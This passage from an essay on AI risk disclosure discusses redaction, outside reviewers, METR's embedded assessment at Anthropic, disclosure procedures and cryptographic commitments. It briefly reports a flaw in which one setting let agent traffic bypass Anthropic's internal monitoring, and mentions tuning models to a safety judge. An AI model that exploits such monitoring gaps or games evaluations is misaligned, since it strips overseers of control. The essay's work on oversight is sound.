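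The judge's decision thresholds are an exception to the rule that decision rules are harmless to publish. If MLCommons published them along with the judge's prompts, developers could tune their models to satisfy the judge instead of the safety standard. This would spoil the test, though it would not help anyone build a weapon. The same argument doesn't justify hiding a threshold that a developer sets for itself, such as the invented developer's 10%, because only that developer can tune the model, and it already knows the threshold.

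### Harmless pieces that combine

MLCommons also withheld the breakdown of each model's results by harm and by type of attack. Separate averages give an attacker little help, but the breakdown could show which model to download and which type of attack to try first for a particular harm.

Maple and colleagues say they withheld each model's results by harm mainly for statistical reasons. Each model answered only 24 plain requests per category, so a single answer moves its score by about 4 percentage points, and they could not calculate a margin of error that included the judge's mistakes. They plan to publish more detailed results when they can. For weapons capable of mass harm, however, they expect to publish nothing more detailed than averages across models, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. For child sexual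 exploitation, they expect to publish each model's results in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse could use them.

Averaging across models hides information that honest readers could use. In the plain condition, 3.65% of responses about these weapons were unsafe, which is 7 out of 192 if each model answered each request once. A company choosing a model would want to know whether one model gave all seven unsafe answers or seven models gave one each.

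MLCommons can see all of its own results before it decides what to release, but nobody can do this across developers. One company might publish the stage at which most novices fail, and another might publish that its model is unusually good at that stage. Each could reasonably judge its own statement harmless, even though the two together could help an attacker. Similarly, a single chemical plant's accident estimate may be harmless until someone collects thousands of them. This is a reason to review developers' reports together, but a weak reason to withhold sample sizes, which don't help an attacker no matter how many he collects.

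### Evidence that is itself dangerous

Sometimes a developer can't separate evidence from operational detail, because the attack itself is the best proof that a model can produce a working one. A description such as "the model completed the task" is safer, but readers then have to trust the developer's judgment about what counted as completion.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the conflict by testing something harmless that requires similar skills. Hong and colleagues used non-pathogenic materials and biologically unconnected tasks, so a participant who passed them all would not have made a dangerous virus. This is probably much of the reason they could publish so freely. The test was less direct as a result, because participants never had to join the steps into one project, obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers caution against concluding from the results that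 a novice could do these things.

A developer that uses a harmless substitute therefore has to argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the dangerous task. It can publish its results on the substitute in full, but the argument may depend on details of the dangerous task that it can't publish. The developer then redacts less of its case, but the redacted part may be the most important.

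### Conclusions that are themselves dangerous

Withholding a method doesn't help when the conclusion itself is dangerous. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work. A country that wanted one still had to solve many technical problems, but it no longer had to worry about wasting its effort on something impossible.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a group will attempt a project only if the expected benefit to it exceeds the cost. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, *B* is what success would be worth to it, and *C* is the cost of trying, it goes ahead when

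*p × B > C*, which is the same as *p > C ÷ B*

If a group values success 20 times as much as what it would give up to try, it will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 5%. A group that puts the chance at 1% does nothing. If a developer then announces that an AI model can guide a beginner through the work, the group might raise its estimate to 30% and start, even though it has learned nothing about how to do it.

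An announcement is most dangerous when it is surprising, names a specific route to harm, and concerns a model its audience can get. News that a model can help with weapons is less useful to outsiders if the model is unreleased than if they can download it. The developer also cannot withdraw a downloadable model. MLCommons accepted some risk when it published the names and grades of eight downloadable models, since attackers could use the results to find the weaker ones. The risk seems modest because MLCommons used already known attacks and published only overall results for each model.

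This argument gives a developer almost no reason to hide a reassuring conclusion, because "threshold not crossed" would, if anything, discourage an attacker. It does apply to alarming conclusions, which are the ones people most need to hear.

A developer that publishes every "low" rating and withholds every "high" one won't hide the bad news for long either, because readers will learn to treat a missing rating as "high". US intelligence agencies avoid a similar problem by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist, whether or not they do. A developer that did the same would have to withhold its "low" ratings too, and the public would learn nothing.

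A developer can usually do better by making the conclusion less specific or delaying it. It could announce that a model has reached a dangerous level of biological capability without naming the task, and give the specific finding to the manufacturers or laboratories that can block its misuse. It could also wait until it has added a safeguard. Delaying a few weeks to do this is much easier to defend than staying silent for as long as the model is in use, which would leave people exposed to a danger they hadn't been told about.

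## Letting someone else inspect the withheld methods

A developer that publishes every harmless part of its method still has to withhold some evidence, such as the invented developer's weapons tasks and the plans its model wrote in response. Readers may still want to know whether those plans deserved to count as successes. The developer can use *delegated inspection*, which means showing the plans to someone who can judge them and will keep them secret, and letting that person report to everyone else.

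One competent outsider can catch many of the mistakes that redaction hides. But the public then has to trust the inspector as well as the developer, and the developer usually chooses the inspector and negotiates what she may publish.

### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers outside review of its Risk Reports. The reviewer gets a version whose only gaps are those the company needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic says it would not cut something from this version merely because it is sensitive or might leak, so a reviewer could read the details of a weapons test. The process works like this:

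1. Anthropic selects a reviewer who has experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid. It consults its board and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
2. It sends her the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and expects to spend some time answering her questions.
3. It asks her to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where she disagrees, and how the company could reduce the risk.
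4. She also assesses the redactions without revealing what they hide.

On the redactions, she answers four questions:

- What is their general nature and scope?
- Does she agree with the reasons Anthropic has given for them in public?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Are any of them material to her disagreements with the report?

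The last question is too narrow. Suppose the reviewer agrees that a risk is low, but only because of a passage that the public can't see. Since she doesn't disagree, the passage isn't material to a disagreement, but readers would still want to know that the whole conclusion depends on it. She could mention this in answer to another question, but none of the questions directly covers it.

Anthropic has to complete this process only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted, as explained earlier, if readers of the public version can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this description. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that either of these is true:

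- Its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI is progressing, or Anthropic expects it to progress, at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

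Both conditions concern AI research. A model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent might meet neither, and Anthropic could then black out most of a chapter on chemical weapons without having to show it to a reviewer. Yet the public has the best reason to accept redactions in such chapters, and so most needs an inspector there. The Trust's power to request a review partly fills this gap. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much, though they work for the company they would be criticising.

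Under this definition, Anthropic did not have to commission the review in which METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate. A company can end a voluntary practice, and it can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic put five versions of this policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

A full review of this kind would give readers better reason to believe a conclusion, which helps satisfy every moral ground for disclosure. It would also restore the questioning that accountability requires. But it wouldn't make a vague rating more precise, so someone deciding what to do about a "low" risk might trust the rating more without learning what "low" means.

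### Assessors inside the company

A reviewer who reads a report mostly checks what the company wrote down, while an embedded assessor works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to hosting such assessors and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

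METR had already tried embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw METR observed, in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Another bug had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. A reviewer who only questioned the company about its report would probably have missed these flaws, because Anthropic didn't know about them.

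What the public learns from such an assessment is a separate matter. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting:

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place | No outside pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | Which developer, for what purpose, and when | People may mistake taking part for passing |
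| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, uncertainties and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing weaknesses |

An assessor can make a company safer at any of these levels, because she reports to the company in private. But at the first two, citizens get almost nothing to judge the risk by. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, in which the assessors keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. Asking whether redactions are material is better than asking Anthropic's question, because it covers redacted material that supports a conclusion as well as material behind a disagreement.

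They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would let the company withhold the findings the public most needs.

#### What a developer may cut

Charnock and colleagues summarise Amodei's proposed limits on redaction. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

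The ban on removing bad news is valuable, but "commercially sensitive" can be read broadly. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model is both a trade secret and a clue to how capable the model might be. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said such overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Two other people said that as recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

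On October 15, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Under the announced terms, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can tell the public whether it thinks those redactions were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

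Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, so the evaluator looking at the most dangerous material has the least freedom to report on it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review, and that it requires approval of new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate. Inexperience might justify checking a draft for dangerous details, but it doesn't justify a general power to stop publication.

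#### Choosing the inspector

A developer that chooses its own inspector can also look for a lenient one. In the earlier example, where 10% of models were high risk, a reviewer who let through only 10% of false "low" ratings reduced the chance that a model rated "low" was dangerous to about 1.2%. Suppose that the developer privately asks three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes whichever review is favourable. The chance that at least one of them passes a false "low" is

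*1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%*

A reader who sees the favourable review should then put the chance of high risk at about 3.1%. Every reviewer is as good as before, but more than twice as many of the "low" ratings are wrong. A power to veto publication can have the same effect if nobody knows about the unpublished reviews.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent this kind of shopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of AI legislation. An official who assigned inspectors under such a law would solve a problem Anthropic can't solve alone, because even if Anthropic promised to choose honestly, it would still be choosing its own inspectors.

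Embedded assessors can provide much of the information that the accountability ground requires, but someone else has to impose consequences. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go first to a senior employee responsible for safety and, if unresolved, to the board or another oversight body. As a later step, they suggest a government body for the worst cases. Of these, only the government body would have powers that did not come from the company. Charnock and colleagues would also preserve assessors' whistleblowing rights, which could matter for the rescue ground if an assessor found a danger to outsiders that the company would not report.

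### A procedure for withholding

Anthropic's reviewers and assessors judge redactions after the company has made or proposed them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would bring outsiders into the decision itself. His code for AI safety research includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

| Level | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Researchers release the code, lawful data, test procedure and overall results |
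| L1: public with redactions | They remove dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and record why |
| L2: controlled access | They share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
| L3: delayed release | They announce now that something is missing and why, and release it when the danger has fallen |

Navaie's comparison is with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on harmful side effects without publishing how to synthesise the drug. Under his procedure, a restriction would go through these steps:

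1. A committee meets, with at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject. If the research will support a decision to release a model, a standing body with recorded minutes takes over, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments.
2. The committee completes and signs a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how; how plausible and harmful that would be; whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger; the level of the ladder; and a date or condition for reconsidering. If a part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction.
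3. A public log records the categories of withheld material, the level, the date for reconsideration and the members' names.
4. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee, or a delay past the agreed date. A fresh committee then reviews the case, with at least half its members new.

This would require much more of a developer than the "very high-level" justifications that Anthropic's policy warns readers to expect. A company would have to justify its old secrets again, and people would know who had approved keeping them.

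The form would also help to separate public safety from commercial interest. Navaie intends the ladder to cover both, but a developer filling in the form would have to say who could misuse the material. A developer hiding a profitable training method would struggle to do this unless the method was also dangerous, so it would be harder to pass off a trade secret as a safety precaution.

The procedure has weak points when a company uses it. The lead researcher has a vote on withholding her own material, and the company's safety team can take the outside expert's place where the knowledge is proprietary, although important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. A challenger also has to argue about a passage she hasn't read. The code is a proposal for researchers, and there is little evidence yet of how it would work in practice. Navaie has some evidence that researchers need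 such a code. In a pilot, he looked at ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. He classified the papers alone, and with so few of them, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

Navaie's public log partly satisfies the democratic ground, because citizens could debate the pattern of secrecy without seeing what is withheld. It meets the standard of second-order publicity only if citizens or their representatives have also approved the rules on secrecy.

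### Sealing the evidence for later

Delaying release works for evidence that becomes less dangerous with time, such as an attack on software that the maintainer is about to fix. It works less well for a weapons recipe, which may be just as dangerous in ten years. A developer that promises release "when risks reduce" may never have to release anything, so it should also set a date to reconsider.

Delayed publication, even when it reliably happens, helps some people more than others. If a developer publishes its full test records after two years, specialists can then judge whether it was careful, and a regulator could still penalise it. But people who had to decide whether to accept a job, buy the product or vote for a law will already have decided. Anyone who needed the details to block an attack will have gone two years without them.

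During the wait, the developer might quietly improve the records. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this detectable:

1. The developer adds a long random string to the document and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. It publishes the result, called a hash, with its risk report.
3. Later it gives the document and the random string to the public or to an inspector.
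4. They run the same procedure and compare hashes. If the developer has changed even a comma, the two will almost certainly differ.

With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or find another document with the same hash. The random string stops readers from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash. If the invented developer hashed only its number of successes, a reader could hash every number from 0 to 60 and see which one matched.

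In April 2026, Anthropic used commitments in its work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had not yet fixed most of them, so Anthropic's security researchers described some of the flaws without naming the software. They published hashes of the vulnerability reports and attacks they held, and promised to release the documents after giving the maintainers time to respond. This was a sensible use of commitments because each document would become less dangerous once its flaw was fixed, and the maintainers could check the claims in the meantime.

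A hash proves that a document existed in a particular form by a particular date, but not that the document is true or the research any good. Anthropic could have hashed its survey of 16 employees, and the lowest available answer would still have been "under 50%". A company could even use hashes to mislead. To look farsighted about five yes-or-no questions, it could publish 32 hashes, one for every possible set of answers, and later reveal only the document that turned out to be right.

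Commitments are therefore most useful when an inspector can check them. California's statute requires larger developers to keep unredacted information for five years, but without a hash, an investigator would find it hard to tell whether an archived file was the original. If a developer also hashed its weapons tasks and answer key before a test, an inspector could confirm that nobody had rewritten the key after seeing the model's answers. This would partly satisfy the accountability ground, but only if someone has the power to open the file.

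### Secret evidence in court

British courts have had to decide whether showing secret evidence to a representative is an adequate substitute for showing it to the person it affects. When the government relies on secret intelligence against a terrorism suspect, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can read it, argue for more disclosure, and challenge it in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the suspect without permission.

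*A v United Kingdom* (2009) concerned eleven men whom Britain had detained without charge after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could do important work, but held that they couldn't do it usefully unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct them effectively. An allegation that a detainee had met named people at particular times and places might be specific enough. Two of the men knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence of money moving through bank accounts, but the evidence that supposedly linked the money to terrorism remained secret. The court found that they and two others had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

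Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, nine judges in the House of Lords applied the same principle to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects without a criminal trial. A suspect had to know the essence of the case against him, though not necessarily its details or sources. If he knew only general assertions and the case depended decisively on secret material, the hearing was unfair, however convincing that material was. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the European decision, which he thought was wrong.

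A developer could object that its situation is different because it isn't accusing or detaining anyone. A suspect may also know something that his advocate could never guess, such as that he was in another city on the day of an alleged meeting, but members of the public have no comparable knowledge about a model's test results. Even British law doesn't give everyone affected by secret evidence the same protection. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance sued for discrimination. His liberty was not at stake, and the Supreme Court did not require the government to tell him the essence of its secret case.

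These differences weaken the analogy. But members of the public can also tell a delegate how much danger they would accept and which mistakes they fear most. They can't instruct anyone to object to a 10% threshold if they don't know what the threshold is. Some of them also know facts that the delegate has missed. A virologist might recognise from a general description of the tasks that the test left out the easiest route to a weapon. And although nobody has accused the public of anything, an innocent person has at least as strong a claim as a suspect to know why someone is putting her in danger.

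The suspects had an advantage that the public lacks with METR, because a special advocate argues before a judge who can quash a control order. METR has to both make the argument and judge it, and it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

The court cases suggest a sensible minimum for disclosure, though they don't prove that the public has a right to the developer's evidence. The delegate can keep the tasks and the model's answers secret, while the public learns the specific danger, the most serious doubts, and the threshold, results and reasoning that citizens need to judge the decision.

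### Paying the wrong person

A debtor can normally settle a debt by paying the creditor's agent only if the creditor authorised the agent to collect it. If the debtor picks a trustworthy stranger and pays him instead, the debtor still owes the money until the stranger passes it on or the creditor accepts the arrangement.

When Anthropic shows its evidence to METR, it chooses who receives what it owes to others. This matters less on the autonomy ground, where people need a believable and usable account of the risk. If METR's report gives them one, they have what they were owed, regardless of who appointed METR. The appointment matters more on the democratic ground, because METR can judge whether a test was sound but has no authority to decide for citizens how much danger is acceptable. A committee of elected representatives, or an inspectorate created by a legislature, would have a better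 claim to that authority. On the rescue ground, an inspector is the wrong recipient unless she passes the details on, because a DNA manufacturer needs them to block a dangerous order.

This assumes that a developer has several duties to different people. Someone could instead hold that it has a single duty to disclose, and that autonomy, rescue, democracy and accountability are four reasons for it. The developer would weigh these reasons together against the danger of publication. If the danger outweighed them, it could withhold the material, and giving METR extensive access might make up for a public report with little detail. This view is simpler, and it avoids counting a person's interests several times when she is a customer, a voter and a potential victim.

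Treating disclosure as a single duty gives strange results when the recipients differ. Someone who owes four people $100 each can't settle all four debts by paying one of them $400. The danger also depends on who receives the information. Publishing the weapons tasks could be disastrous, while showing them to six assessors on a company computer carries a much smaller risk, and giving one finding to a manufacturer might reduce the danger overall. Whether the hazard outweighs the duty to disclose should therefore be asked separately for each recipient. A defender of the single duty could reply that it requires giving each recipient the right information. That is reasonable, but it is then hard to see how a single duty differs from several.

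### What the developer still owes

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of conflicting duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that people have many *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others, and that each is binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. A man who has promised to meet a friend does the right thing if he stops on the way to help accident victims. Ross thought the man should feel no shame about this but still had a duty to make it up to his friend somehow.

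Ross had no formula for weighing duties and left it to judgment in each case. The duty not to harm others usually outweighs a duty to publish instructions for a weapon. In less obvious cases, the developer is weighing its own duties against each other and can easily favour the more convenient one, which is another reason to involve outsiders in the decision.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams developed the idea that the obligation a person doesn't meet in such a conflict still matters. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other can drop the false one and has no reason to miss it, but someone who can meet only one of two obligations may choose correctly and still have good reason to regret not meeting the other. Philosophers call what is left of the unmet obligation a *moral remainder*. Joel Feinberg gave the example of a hiker caught in a blizzard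 who breaks into a stranger's cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker is right to do this, but he should pay the owner afterwards.

Some philosophers deny that a developer that justifiably withholds a method still owes anything. They think the duty to disclose methods never covered cases where disclosure is too dangerous, so the developer has met its duty completely. This view fits the hiker's case poorly, because it suggests that the owner had no claim to a cabin that a freezing hiker needed, and then it is hard to see why the hiker should pay. Adding a separate duty of compensation brings back most of what Ross described. Ross's account is more natural, because a citizen who can't check a risk has lost something even if the developer had an excellent reason to withhold the method.

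The right remedy for a reader who is denied the methods depends on what she has lost. The developer should at least tell her that it has withheld something, why, and when it will reconsider. It should also publish everything that is safe to publish and let someone with a public mandate inspect the rest.

It may also owe her a lower risk. The invented developer's result meant "not crossed" under the lenient decision rule and "cannot rule out" under the stricter one. If outsiders could see the evidence, they could argue about which rule was reasonable. A developer that has to hide the evidence removes that check, so it should use the stricter rule, even if that means more testing, stronger safeguards or a later release.

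Secrecy should not help the developer after an accident either. If its model contributes to an attack and the victims must prove that the developer was careless, the documents they need may be the ones it withheld. It would be fairer to require the developer either to show a court, in a closed hearing if necessary, that it had taken proper care, or to compensate the victims even if they cannot prove carelessness. This would help little after a global catastrophe, when there might be no court and not enough money, which is one more reason to make up for secrecy with caution beforehand.

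These substitutes are for information that is too dangerous to disclose. If a developer hides a sample size because it is embarrassing, or a safety result because it would help a competitor, no comparable danger outweighs the public's claim, so the developer still owes people the information itself.
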